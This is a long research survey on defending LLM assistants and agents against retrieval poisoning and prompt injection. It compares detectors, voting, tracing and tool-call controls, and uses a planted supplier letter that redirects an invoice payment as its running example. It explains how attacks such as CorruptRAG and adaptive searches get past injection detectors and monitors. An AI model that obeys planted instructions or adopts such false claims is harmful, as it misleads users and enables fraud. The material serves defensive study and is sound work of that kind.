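An assistant's saved notes are also a document store, but one that the assistant writes itself. In the attack on Muse, researchers altered such notes with their own code. An attacker who has only text to work with needs an extra step, because the assistant has to read a false claim in one session and save it before it can do harm in another:

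$$P(\text{false answer}) = P(\text{saved}) \cdot P(\text{fetched} \mid \text{saved}) \cdot P(\text{adopted} \mid \text{fetched})$$

Zou and colleagues' test of an agent gives some idea of the last two factors. The agent alternated between reasoning and searching a store until it had an answer. With five planted texts per question, the attack succeeded 72% of the time on Natural Questions, 58% on HotpotQA and 52% on MS-MARCO. These rates are well below the 91–99% for the simpler application, perhaps because the agent worded its own searches, which the planted texts matched less closely.

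The store in this test contained reference texts that the agent had not written, so the results don't show how often an agent would save a false claim or how long the claim would last. If the accounts assistant reads the planted letter and saves "Halden Paper's account number has changed", the note doesn't show that the claim came from an outside email. A later provenance check would attribute the note to the company's own assistant. Storing the source of each claim with the note would avoid this, and would let someone find the notes to delete once the letter turns out to be false.

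### Why a detector has nothing to recognise

Injection detectors look for instructions, so they can miss a planted text that only makes a false claim. Zhang and colleagues tested a language model as the detector on Natural Questions. It flagged 95% of planted texts that contained instructions, which reduced that attack's success rate to 6%. It flagged only 10% of the CorruptRAG texts, which make false claims without instructions, and that attack still succeeded 92–94% of the time. In the CorruptRAG test, it also flagged 20% of harmless texts, twice the rate for planted ones.

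Adding instructions to the answering model's prompt to guard against injection also helped little. The success rate of planted instructions fell from 78% to 63%, but CorruptRAG's stayed at 92–94%.

An attacker loses little by leaving instructions out of the planted texts. In Zou and colleagues' tests on Natural Questions, with five planted texts per question, instructions succeeded for 62% of questions and PoisonedRAG's false statements succeeded for 97%. Instructions have an advantage only when the attacker wants something that a false fact can't achieve, such as making an assistant send its user's files to a stranger.

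A detector could still learn the patterns of a particular attack. For example, CorruptRAG's first version follows a fixed template that a filter could easily search for. But the general claim that older documents are out of date also appears in genuine corrections, product recalls and notices of new bank details. A filter that removed every document making that claim would leave the assistant working from the old versions.

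### Controlling who can write to the store

All of these attacks depend on getting a document into the store. The experiments assume the attacker can do this, so they don't measure how well restricting write access protects a company. A company may also be unable to restrict who edits public sources. Zou and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents.

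The results show that limiting the number of documents is a weak substitute for restricting who adds them. With GPT-3.5 on Natural Questions, PoisonedRAG succeeded 92% of the time with five texts in Zou and colleagues' tests and 54% with one in Zhang and colleagues'. But CorruptRAG succeeded at least 90% of the time with one text on the same model and collection. Removing exact duplicates didn't help, because the five PoisonedRAG texts for each question were all worded differently.

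The company could keep outside correspondence in a separate store and have the accounts assistant answer questions about bank details only from documents that the finance team has approved. This would stop the planted letter whatever its wording. But until someone approves a new document, the assistant will give old information. The protection also depends on the approver, since the colleague who filed the planted letter in good faith might have approved it too.

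### Filtering what the retriever returns

Other defences try to keep the planted passage out of the prompt or weaken its influence with more evidence. The following results are for Natural Questions, except the two for Confundo, which are for Harry Potter questions.

| Defence | Attack | Success without | Success with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrase the question before searching | PoisonedRAG, five texts | 97% | 87% |
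| Rephrase the question before searching | CorruptRAG, template version | 97% | 91% |
| Rephrase the question and the fetched passages | Confundo | 88% | 73% |
| Reorder passages with a second relevance model | Confundo | 88% | 78% |
| Fetch more passages, strengthened version | PoisonedRAG, one text | 69% | 14% |
| Fetch more passages, strengthened version | CorruptRAG, template version | 97% | 80% |

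Rephrasing the question makes it less similar to a planted text that copies its wording, but the two still have the same subject. Rephrasing also adds a model call before every search. Reordering the passages with a relevance model didn't help much because a planted text is relevant to the question, and the model doesn't measure whether a passage is true.

Fetching more passages worked well against a single PoisonedRAG text, which only states a false answer and can be outnumbered, but it worked much less well against CorruptRAG. PoisonedRAG also still works if the attacker can add more texts. When Zou and colleagues fetched 50 passages, about five of them planted, the attack succeeded 41% of the time on HotpotQA. The model also had to process ten times as many passages, which increases the computation needed for every answer.

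Perplexity filters look for unnatural writing. Perplexity is a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text of $n$ words:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

A string of random characters has a very high perplexity, so a filter can catch attacks that rely on garbled text. Zou and colleagues found that a threshold strict enough to catch most PoisonedRAG texts also flagged a large share of genuine ones. Hu and colleagues included fluency in Confundo's training, and its texts had an average perplexity of about 13, compared with 23 for the genuine Harry Potter material. A filter that flags high perplexity would therefore tend to flag the genuine text before Confundo's.

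### Answering from each passage separately

Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, accept that some fetched passages may be false and limit how much each one can change the final answer. Their system, RobustRAG, has the model answer the question from each passage separately and then combines the answers, so a planted passage can't affect what the model concludes from the others. This should remove CorruptRAG's main advantage, which comes from discrediting the other documents.

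The guarantee is easiest to see with multiple-choice questions, where RobustRAG takes a majority vote. Suppose the application fetches ten passages and the attacker has planted two of them. The planted passages have pushed out the two lowest-ranked genuine ones, so eight genuine passages remain. Let $n_1$ be the number of those eight that support the leading answer and $n_2$ the number that support the runner-up. The attacker can add at most two votes to the runner-up, so the leading answer is certain to win if

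$$n_1 - n_2 > 2$$

| Votes from the eight genuine passages | Worst case after two planted votes | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| 6 to 2 | 6 to 4 | Yes |
| 5 to 2, with one giving no answer | 5 to 4 | Yes |
| 5 to 3 | 5 to 5 | No |
| 2 to 0, with six giving no answer | 2 to 2 | No |

The guarantee holds whatever the planted passages contain, including instructions or an invented history, and even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works. But it only protects the answer that most genuine passages support, which may be wrong.

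Votes don't work directly for written answers, because "Everest" and "the highest mountain is Mount Everest" would count as different answers. RobustRAG therefore extracts keywords from each answer, keeps those that appear often enough, and asks the model to answer again from the keywords alone. For short answers, Xiang and colleagues required a keyword to appear in at least

$$\min(0.2\,n,\ 3)$$

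of the $n$ answers that the passages produced. If all ten passages give an answer, a keyword needs to appear in two of them. One planted passage then can't get its own false keyword through, but two can. If only five passages give an answer, the threshold is one, and a single planted passage is enough. A higher threshold would block more false keywords but also discard more correct ones.

Xiang and colleagues tested the system mainly with one planted passage in ten, using 100 questions from each of three question sets. They report certified accuracy, the share of questions for which they can prove the answer stays correct whatever the planted passage contains. It was 69–71% for multiple-choice questions but only 26–38% for short written answers. The proof requires the correct answer and a clean set of passages, so an operator can't use it to check whether a particular live answer is safe.

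An operator can still use the vote count. If at most two of the ten passages are false and the winning answer leads by more than two votes, it must also lead among the genuine passages. An application could show such answers normally and refer closer votes to a person. This method depends on there being at most two false passages, which the operator can't verify from the votes.

RobustRAG did better against actual attacks than its certified figures. With one planted passage, two older attacks (planted instructions and PoisonedRAG) succeeded at most 15% of the time, compared with 37–100% without the defence. Neither attack was designed to defeat RobustRAG, so the certified figures are safer to rely on against an attacker who knows about the defence.

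The drawbacks were moderate. With Llama 2, accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell from 79% to 78% when there was no attack. Quality fell more for long answers. The score for biographies written by Mistral-7B dropped from 78.4 to between 63.4 and 71.2. Answers took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long. The slowdown was less than tenfold because each of the ten model calls reads only one passage.

Voting fails when too few genuine passages contain the answer. If half of the ten passages are planted, certified accuracy is zero. A single planted letter is enough if only one genuine document on the drive gives Halden Paper's account number. The two letters then get one vote each, and the other eight passages, which cover deliveries and prices, don't break the tie. RobustRAG also wasn't designed for questions that require combining facts from several passages, since the model never reads them together.

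More copies of the old number would help against the thief, since three past invoices and the genuine letter would give it a four-to-one majority over the number in one planted letter. But the same vote would also reject a real notice that Halden Paper had changed banks. Voting works poorly for facts that change because it favours whatever appears most often in the company's files.

The vote also counts passages rather than documents, so one planted letter gets three votes if the indexing software splits it into three passages that all give the false number. An application could allow each document or sender only one vote, but it would need to record which document and sender each passage came from.

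### Tracing a bad answer back to its source

When a false answer gets through, the company can still look for the document that caused it. Suppose Halden Paper complains that it hasn't been paid. If the application logged the passages used for each answer, someone can search those passages for the account number in the payment order and find the planted letter. The file's history shows who added it and what else arrived from the same address. The log also shows which other answers used the letter.

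Removing the letter from the index protects later answers immediately because the attack changed the store, not the model. This makes retrieval poisoning easier to repair than false training data, provided the assistant hasn't copied the number into its saved notes.

The search is harder when the answer contains no distinctive value. One method is to ask the question again with each passage left out in turn and see which omission changes the answer, which takes five extra model calls for five passages. This can fail if the attacker planted two similar passages, because removing either one leaves the other in place. RobustRAG makes the search easier because its separate answers already show which passages support the false answer.

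Zou and colleagues consider manual tracing impractical as a general defence, because a wrong answer can have many other causes and somebody would have to investigate each one. Lu and colleagues mention two tracing systems, RAGForensics and RAGOrigin, but didn't test either against ToxicRAG. Tracing also can't start until someone notices the wrong answer. In accounts, the supplier will eventually complain, but by then the thief may have moved the €18,400. A wrong answer about something like which of two products is safer may never lead to a complaint.

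## Experiments on detectors that inspect text

Developers train detectors on text like the planted letter's instruction to omit the change of account from the summary. In published tests, the better detectors catch most injections that the attacker wrote in advance, but they do much worse when the attacker can revise the text after a failed attempt. Some detectors also flag so much harmless text that an assistant can't complete its tasks.

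### How the checks work

The simplest check searches for phrases or patterns typical of injections, as Khodayari and colleagues did on the web. The check takes under a millisecond, and anyone can see why it flagged something, but it misses any wording its patterns don't cover. In *The Mirror Design Pattern* (2026), a set of 75 patterns was right 99.2% of the time when it flagged an input but caught only 14.1% of malicious inputs.

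A trained classifier is a small neural network that has learned from examples labelled harmless or malicious. It gives each text a score between 0 and 1, and the application flags the text if the score reaches a chosen threshold. A lower threshold catches more injections but also flags more harmless text. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested fifteen classifiers, nearly all with fewer than 600 million parameters, much smaller than most models they protect. Many can read only 512 tokens at a time, or about a page, so an application has to split a longer document and check each part. Otherwise, the classifier never reads the rest.

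A larger model can act as a judge. Liu gave one the user's request and a tool result, and asked whether the result tried to make the assistant do something the user had not asked for. The score was the probability that the answer would start with "Yes" rather than "No". A judge can use context that most classifiers lack. For example, an instruction to forward a file looks more suspicious if the user asked only for a summary. But the judge also has to read the attacker's text, which might mislead it in the same way as the assistant.

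Spotlighting, which Hines, Lopez and colleagues proposed in 2024, marks outside text in the prompt to help the model distinguish it from instructions. A related method, prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the outside text. Neither can block anything, because the model still decides whether to follow instructions in the outside text, but researchers often test both methods alongside detectors.

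*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes two other checks that test whether a text diverts a model from a known task. DataSentinel tells a separate model to repeat a secret key and ignore the text that follows. If the model fails to repeat the key, the text has evidently diverted it, and DataSentinel flags the text. MELON runs the assistant a second time on the same tool results, but replaces the user's request with a harmless one to summarise them. If both runs produce the same tool call, the call probably came from the tool results rather than the user's request.

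If the planted letter tells the assistant to make the payment, the assistant might propose that payment even in MELON's second run, which asks only for a summary, and MELON would flag it. If the letter just states a false account number, the second run would probably produce only a summary, and MELON would let the real payment through.

### Fixed attacks in AgentDojo and elsewhere

Many of these experiments use AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues published in 2024. It gives an agent simulated tools and accounts in four settings: an office workspace, travel booking, banking and the workplace chat service Slack. Liu used 97 of its user tasks, which include updating a password and paying a bill. To simulate an attack, the benchmark puts hostile text in something the agent will read, such as a calendar event. The text is meant to make the agent carry out the attacker's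 goal, such as sending the attacker money. Software then checks whether the agent did so and whether it completed the user's task. An agent's utility is the share of user tasks it completes.

AgentDojo comes with fixed attack templates. A test that uses only these is static, because the attacker wrote the text without regard to the defence and never revises it. A detector can do well in such a test just by recognising the templates. In an adaptive test, the attacker knows the defence or sees its responses, and adjusts the attack.

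Liu measured how well static scores carry over from one test to another. To get reliably labeled tool results, Liu ran AgentDojo's correct tool calls without a language model, once on clean data and once on data containing an attack. When a result differed between the two runs, the version from the run with the attack contained injected text. Liu did the same with τ-bench, a simulation of customer service, and also used BIPIA, a collection of emails, tables and code with inserted attacks.

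In the table, the false alarm figures use each detector's default threshold. The detection figures use a threshold that flags 1% of the harmless texts in the same test. Liu chose that threshold on the test data, which favours the detectors.

| Detector | Harmless AgentDojo results flagged | AgentDojo tasks stopped by a false alarm | Injections caught: AgentDojo | Injections caught: τ-bench | Injections caught: BIPIA |
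|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B as judge | not tested | not tested | 55.3% | 78.3% | 8.3% |

With the false alarm rate held the same on both benchmarks, PIGuard was the best detector on BIPIA but nearly useless on AgentDojo. At its default threshold, it caught nearly three quarters of AgentDojo's injections but also flagged about a fifth of the harmless results.

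The training data probably explains the difference. PIGuard's developers trained it on 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. Their data also included 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu later planted in τ-bench, but only as short prompts. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the τ-bench results containing instructions from its training data and 55.8% of those containing new ones, so training on the wording didn't help when the surrounding text changed. Liu searched most of Horizon-Labs' agent-related training data and found no text copied from the three benchmarks' attacks. But Horizon-Labs' developers had trained it on instructions planted in documents and tool responses, the form that agent attacks take.

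A company choosing a detector should therefore test it on its own assistant's tool results. The study is a preprint by a single author, Liu, who used Claude to write the code, run the experiments and draft the text, so independent replication would be useful. The code is public.

Every detector missed some kinds of attack. Injections that ask for a harmless, unrelated task were the hardest to detect. PIGuard caught 93% of these on BIPIA, and no other detector caught more than 39%. Missing a request to write a poem may not matter much, but it suggests that the detectors recognise particular types of attack rather than injection in general.

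### Attackers who can try again

Nasr and colleagues tested twelve defences, some against jailbreaks and some against prompt injection, with attackers who adapted to each one. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and presented the work at USENIX Security in 2026. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

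To test the detectors, they ran an automated search on 80 AgentDojo scenarios from the workspace, travel and Slack settings. The search made up to 800 attempts per scenario, and after each one it received the agent's response and the detector's score and verdict. The table gives results for two of the four models they used as the agent.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: static | Gemini 2.5 Pro: adaptive | Gemini 2.5 Pro: utility | GPT-5 Mini: static | GPT-5 Mini: adaptive | GPT-5 Mini: utility |
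|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 75% | 0% | 47% | 76% |
| PromptGuard (Meta) | 26% | 94% | 72% | 0% | 75% | 77% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 39% | 0% | 81% | 42% |
| Model Armor (Google) | 28% | 90% | 59% | 0% | 56% | 61% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 58% | 0% | 71% | 66% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 39% | 0% | 49% | 54% |

An adaptive rate of 71% means that at least one attempt worked in 71% of the scenarios, not that 71% of hostile emails would get past PIGuard. For a payment assistant, the per-scenario rate is often more relevant, since a thief needs only one success.

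The static attack had a 0% success rate against GPT-5 Mini even without a defence. A vendor who tested a detector on that model with AgentDojo's template could therefore report perfect protection although the detector contributed nothing. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, PromptGuard and Model Armor barely reduced the static attack's success rate. Nasr and colleagues had to leave out some attack goals when they tested Protect AI, so the 81% attack success rate on GPT-5 Mini doesn't show that the detector made the model more vulnerable.

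PIGuard resisted attacks best, but it reduced the share of tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74% to 39%. Some of its resistance may therefore come from blocking so much text that the agent could do little at all.

DataSentinel had a separate test on simple text classification, and the attack got past it in every case.

Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Participants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls but didn't know whether it had a defence. They beat every challenge. On the 29 scenarios that were also given to the automated search, the participants together succeeded in all of them and the search in 69%. This comparison favours the participants, because up to several hundred of them worked on each scenario. Among those who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75%.

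Most individual submissions failed. Between 1.0% and 23.8% succeeded against PromptGuard, depending on the agent's model. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded more often with PromptGuard (23.8%) than without it (9.3%). This is probably due to differences in who submitted attacks and how often, since a detector that only blocks text has no obvious way to help an attacker. The success rate per submission is therefore a poor measure of a defence when participants choose how much effort to make.

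### A cheaper attacker, and why the figures differ

An attacker can rarely make 800 attempts and see the detector's score after each one. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a more limited attacker, who learns only how many times a planted text succeeded. Over six rounds, a language model writes new texts based on the earlier attempts. *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) had already argued for testing defenses in general against adaptive attacks.

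With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, PIGuard blocked every static attack, but AutoDojo's attacks succeeded against it 28.0% of the time. The success rate rose from 7.2% for static attacks to 15.4% for AutoDojo's against ProtectAI, and from 12.6% to 33.4% against DataFilter, which uses a language model to remove injected text instead of only flagging it. Six of the ten defences in the study work on text. The other four restrict what the agent may do, and most of those held up better.

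The two studies give very different figures for PIGuard, largely because they measured different things.

| | Nasr and colleagues | Ma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | Up to 800 per scenario | Six rounds |
| Feedback to the attacker | Agent's response, detector's score and verdict | Number of successes |
| What counts as success | Any attempt works in the scenario | The final text works, tested across several user requests |
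| Agent's model | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o-mini |
| Success against PIGuard | 71% | 28.0% |

The number of attempts and the feedback probably account for much of the gap, but neither study changed one factor at a time. The agent's model also matters, and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, AutoDojo succeeded against PIGuard only 4.6% of the time. The 71% is closer to what a determined attacker with a copy of the detector could achieve, and the 28.0% is closer to what someone could achieve by planting texts and checking whether any money arrived.

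The attacker's chances also depend on how much the user leaves unspecified. Ma and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by whether the user specified everything, left details such as the payee to a document, or told the agent to do whatever a document said. With GPT-4o-mini and PIGuard, AutoDojo succeeded in 17.3% of the fully specified tasks and 54.2% of those that left the whole action to a document. "Pay the open invoice from Halden Paper" specifies the action but leaves the account number to the files. If the employee typed the number from a trusted record, the attacker would have less to influence.

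### Retraining and false alarms

Defenders can also adapt. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) describes attacks that use pop-ups on web pages. The attacks compromised two web agents protected by a detector called WARD-2B in 91.5% and 87.0% of runs. After the researchers retrained the detector on their attack pages, both rates fell to zero.

To test for false alarms, they replaced the hostile pop-ups with legitimate notices. The original detector flagged 1.1% of these pages for each agent. The retrained one flagged 38.9% for one agent and 76.7% for the other, as well as more than 40% of harmless pop-ups from a different benchmark. It had apparently learned to recognise pop-ups more than attacks. In a separate test on ordinary pages, with or without a cookie banner, the original detectors raised no alarms. Harmless test pages that look nothing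 like the attacks can therefore make a detector seem more precise than it is.

PIGuard's developers tried to reduce false alarms on harmless prompts that contain words typical of attacks. But in Liu's tests, PIGuard flagged 24.6% of excerpts from README files, which explain how to install and use software. Liu found that tables, badges and links, rather than the instructions, caused many of these alarms. Removing the markup reduced the rate to 5.6%.

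Detectors can also raise false alarms on tool results. PIGuard gave its highest possible score, 1.00, to a message that only confirmed a password change. ProtectAI v2 wrongly flagged 1.2% of business emails, but 30.1% of AgentDojo's tool results and 66.9% of those from τ-bench. A low false alarm rate on ordinary prose is therefore weak evidence of how a detector will treat the records an agent reads. Rates on the two agent benchmarks were fairly consistent, and a company can measure its own rate without inventing any attacks.

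One false alarm can stop a whole task. AgentDojo's tasks involved about 3.5 tool results each, and PIGuard flagged something in 59.8% of them. If its errors had been independent, the share would have been

$$1-(1-0.295)^{3.5}\approx 71\%$$

so the errors were somewhat concentrated in particular tasks. An application could reduce the damage by removing only the flagged passage, but the agent may need that passage to finish the task.

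### How many alarms are real

The share of alarms that are real depends on how common injections are. Let $\pi$ be the share of texts that contain an injection, $R$ the detector's recall (the share of injections it catches) and $F$ its false positive rate. Then

$$\text{share of alarms that are real} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}$$

If about 8 web pages per million contain injections, as the web counts suggest, a detector with 99% recall and a 1% false positive rate would raise about 8 true alarms and 10,000 false ones per million pages. Fewer than one alarm in a thousand would be real. A person who spent a minute on each alarm would need about 167 hours to check them all.

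The numbers look much better at first for a channel under targeted attack. Suppose an accounts inbox receives 1,000 emails during a criminal campaign, 20 of which contain injections.

| Channel | Texts | Injected | Recall | True alarms | False alarms | Injections missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public web pages | 1,000,000 | 8 | 99% | 8 | 10,000 | 0 |
| Accounts inbox, fixed attack texts | 1,000 | 20 | 99% | 20 | 10 | 0 |
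| Accounts inbox, texts adapted to the detector | 1,000 | 20 | 30% | 6 | 10 | 14 |

With fixed attack texts, two thirds of the alarms are real, and someone can easily check all 30. But an attacker who targets a company is also more likely to adapt the text. The last row uses an illustrative recall of 30%, not a measured one, to show that most attacks can get through even when the alarms are fairly credible.

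Web browsing needs a far lower false positive rate. If 8 pages per million contain injections, the detector could wrongly flag only about 8 harmless pages per million for half of its alarms to be real. None of the tests described here could confirm such a rate. Horizon-Labs flagged none of AgentDojo's 339 harmless results. But by a standard rule of thumb, zero errors in $n$ independent trials is compatible with a true error rate of up to about $3/n$, or 0.9% here. Confirming a rate of 8 per million would require testing about 375,000 harmless texts with no false alarms.

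How a system responds to an alarm matters as much as its false-alarm rate. An assistant that silently skips one web page in a hundred loses very little, because it can usually find the information elsewhere, but an accounts assistant that skips one supplier letter in a hundred may miss the only copy of an invoice.

### Delay and streamed answers

Small classifiers are fast enough for most uses. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) and *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025) give running times for several detectors. In *Protect* (2025), Avinash, Pareek and Hada measured their own company's product, a 4-billion-parameter model with separate add-ons for injection and three other risks. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026) tested three model-based checks in sequence on security logs.

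| Check | Time per check | Hardware | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 9 ms | H100 | *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* |
| Protect AI v2 | 18 ms | V100, an older chip | *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* |
| Protect, verdict only | 26 ms (median) | H100 | Avinash and colleagues |
| Protect, verdict followed by an explanation | 65 ms to the verdict, 653 ms in all (medians) | Not stated | Avinash and colleagues |
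| Llama Guard 2 | 141 ms | V100 | *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* |
| LangKit Proactive Defence | 4.9 s | V100 | *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* |
| NeMo Guardrails, whole request | 14.1 s (median), compared with 0.3 s unprotected | Not stated | *Constrained-Action AI Remediation* |

These times come from different texts and machines, so only the large differences are meaningful. Protect produces its verdict before its explanation, so a gateway can act after 65 ms while the explanation goes to a log. The NeMo set-up raised the share of attacks caught from 25% to 94.5% and wrongly blocked one harmless log entry. A 14-second check may be acceptable for a security report that nobody is waiting for, but a chat assistant that reads four tool results would spend nearly a minute on such checks, compared with about a quarter of a second at 65 ms each.

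TrueFoundry and Pydantic allow the check to run at the same time as the model, which can hide much of this delay. If the check takes 65 ms and the model takes two seconds, the user waits no longer than they would without the check.

Streamed answers are harder, because the user receives the beginning before the end exists. *SentGuard* (2026) checks an answer sentence by sentence and gives formulas for the total time. For an answer of $N$ tokens in $M$ chunks, a model that produces $v$ tokens per second and a check that takes $D$ seconds, stopping for every check takes

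$$T_{\text{block}} = \frac{N}{v} + MD$$

If the model continues to write the next chunk while the check reads the last one, the total is

$$T_{\text{async}} = \frac{N}{v} + (M-1)\,\max\left(0,\ D-\frac{N}{Mv}\right) + D$$

The average answer had 160 tokens in 16 chunks, and each check took 36 ms, so pausing the model for every check adds 576 ms. If the model keeps writing during the checks at, say, 50 tokens per second, each chunk takes 200 ms. Every check but the last then finishes before the next chunk is written, so the added delay is only 36 ms.

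*ADTGuard* (2026) checks every token, which increased the time for a 1,024-token answer from 19.3 to 21.7 seconds. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) explains that if a check is slower than the model, the application has to hold text back, so the user sees the answer at roughly the speed of the check. All three systems look for harmful answers rather than injections, but checking for injections would cause similar delays.

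A sentence-by-sentence check also has to release each sentence before it has read the next. This is risky when the answer can contain an image address, as in EchoLeak, because the browser may request the image immediately. An application can avoid this by streaming the plain text but holding back links and images until the whole answer has passed the check.

### Long conversations and failed checks

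An attacker can split an instruction across several messages, none of which looks suspicious alone. A detector that checks one message at a time may miss it. Rechecking the whole conversation after every message avoids this, but for ten messages of 500 tokens each, it means processing 27,500 tokens instead of 5,000. A detector limited to 512 tokens also can't process the whole conversation at once.

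An instruction can also arrive in one piece and take effect later. In *CODEL*, Yang, Ou and colleagues (2026) rewrote 48 AgentDojo attacks by hand so that the agent made several reasonable tool calls before doing anything wrong, keeping the attacker's goal and the position of the text the same. Successful attacks rose from 7 to 16 of the 48 against PIGuard, and from 4 to 26 against TSGuard, another guardrail. Yang and colleagues were developing a competing defence and wrote the new versions themselves, so the exact rates may not be typical. Still, anyone investigating an incident should look further back than the message just before the bad action.

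The application also needs a rule for when a check fails or takes too long. TrueFoundry recommends that gateways let traffic through in these cases as a production default. None of these experiments measured the effect of doing so, but some of the published times suggest how much text could go unchecked. In *The Mirror Design Pattern*, Prompt Guard 2 took 324 ms or longer for one input in twenty, so a gateway that waited 300 ms and then let the text through would have left at least those inputs unchecked. The same gateway would also let text through unchecked for almost nine hours a year if the detector were down 0.1% of the time, which many companies would consider good service.

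*Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a production system that takes the stricter approach to prompts too long for its detector. It rejects them all, which affects 2.1% of traffic. This stops attacks in oversized prompts, but it also blocks legitimate long prompts, which in an accounts department might include contracts. A company could set a different rule for each action. If the detector is down, the accounts assistant could continue to answer questions about delivery dates but hold all payments until it is working again.

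### What detectors stop

Detectors stop many attacks by attackers who don't adapt to them. At a 1% false positive rate, Horizon-Labs caught at least 82% of the injections in Liu's two agent benchmarks, and Prompt Guard 2 caught more than half. Most injections on the public web are copies of a few dozen templates, so a detector trained on similar text would probably catch many of them, though none of these studies tested that. Nasr and colleagues bypassed every detector they tried, but still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks.

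Detectors that inspect text also make adaptive attacks less reliable. On GPT-4o-mini, AutoDojo succeeded 52.4% of the time with no defence, compared with 28.0% against PIGuard and 15.4% against ProtectAI. But both filters also reduced the tasks completed without any attack by between a quarter and a half on every model that Ma and colleagues tested.

Detectors also increase the number of attempts an attacker needs. In the scenarios where the automated search against Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded, it typically needed 13 attempts with no defence, 21 with PromptGuard and 46 with PIGuard. That gives a company more chances to notice the attack, provided someone reads the detector's alerts. However, an attacker with a copy of the detector can do much of this work in private, which is a disadvantage of the open detectors that most of these studies used.

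In the supplier payment example, a good detector could make it riskier for the thief to tell the assistant to leave the new account out of the summary. Without that instruction, the assistant might mention the new account to the employee, who might phone to check.

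## Experiments on controlling what the model may do

The thief profits only if the finance system accepts a payment to the false account. An action control checks that payment, not the letter, so better wording doesn't help the thief get past it. In published tests, the stricter action controls let through far fewer attacks than detectors did, even when the attacker adapted. However, they can stop an assistant from finishing much of its ordinary work, and they only cover actions that someone has written a rule for.

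### Three older ideas

Narisetty and colleagues trace these controls to computer security research from the 1970s. Anderson's 1972 planning study for the US Air Force set three requirements for a reference monitor: every action goes through it, attackers can't tamper with it, and it is small enough for people to verify. Copilot's defences failed the first requirement in the ReLeak attacks, because a check on the chat answers did not cover what the code interpreter sent out.

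Least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder set out in 1975, means giving a program only the rights its task requires. An assistant answering a question about a delivery date doesn't need the payment tool, so the application can withhold it for that request.

Biba's integrity rule from 1977 gives programs and data a level of trustworthiness. A program that reads less trustworthy data drops to the level of that data, and no program may change anything above its own level. For an assistant with integrity level $i$, this means

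$$i_{\text{after}} = \min(i_{\text{before}},\ i_{\text{text read}}), \qquad \text{act only if } i_{\text{after}} \ge i_{\text{action}}$$

Untrusted data therefore can't authorise a consequential action. Like David C's advice on privileges, this rule would block genuine invoice payments as well as fraudulent ones if applied strictly. Much of the recent work tries to keep the protection without blocking legitimate actions.

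### Progent: rules on each tool call

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, apply least privilege to tool calls. A Progent rule names a tool and sets conditions on its arguments. For the supplier payment, one rule might be:

`allow create_payment when payee == "Halden Paper" and amount == 18400`

A language model writes the first set of rules from the user's request and the list of tools, before the assistant has read any outside text. Ordinary code then checks every tool call against the rules. It applies "forbid" rules before "allow" rules and blocks any call that no rule covers. If the code blocks a call, the assistant receives an error message and can try another way to complete the task.

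Some tasks need new permissions along the way. If the user asks the assistant to follow a to-do list, nobody knows which tools it needs until it has read the list. After each tool call, a language model first decides whether the rules might need updating, without seeing the tool's result. If so, it reads the result and proposes new rules. A solver, which is a program that settles logical questions exactly, then compares the set of calls $A(P')$ that the new rules allow with the set $A(P)$ that the old ones allowed. Progent applies the update automatically only if

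$$A(P') \subseteq A(P)$$

Any other update expands the assistant's permissions and needs approval. A hostile email might mislead the model that writes the rules, but it can't add a permission unless someone approves it.

The guarantee limits how much the assistant may do, but a smaller set of permitted actions can still contain the wrong one. The rule above allows payment to any account. After reading the planted letter, the model might propose a rule allowing payment only to the account number in the letter. Because this rule is narrower, Progent would apply it without asking anyone and then block a payment to the genuine account.

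With GPT-4o, Progent reduced attack success from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, the benchmark used in many of the detector tests. On another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, it reduced attack success from 70.3% to 3.9%. In these tests, Shi and colleagues automatically approved every request for more permissions, to imitate a careless user. The low rates are therefore evidence that the language model wrote good rules, but little evidence about the value of human approval. The first set of rules alone reduced attack success on AgentDojo to 2.5%.

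### FIDES: labels that follow the data

A rule on argument values can't distinguish values by their source. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system developed at Microsoft that attaches two labels to every piece of data. The integrity label marks the data as trusted or untrusted, and the confidentiality label lists who may read it.

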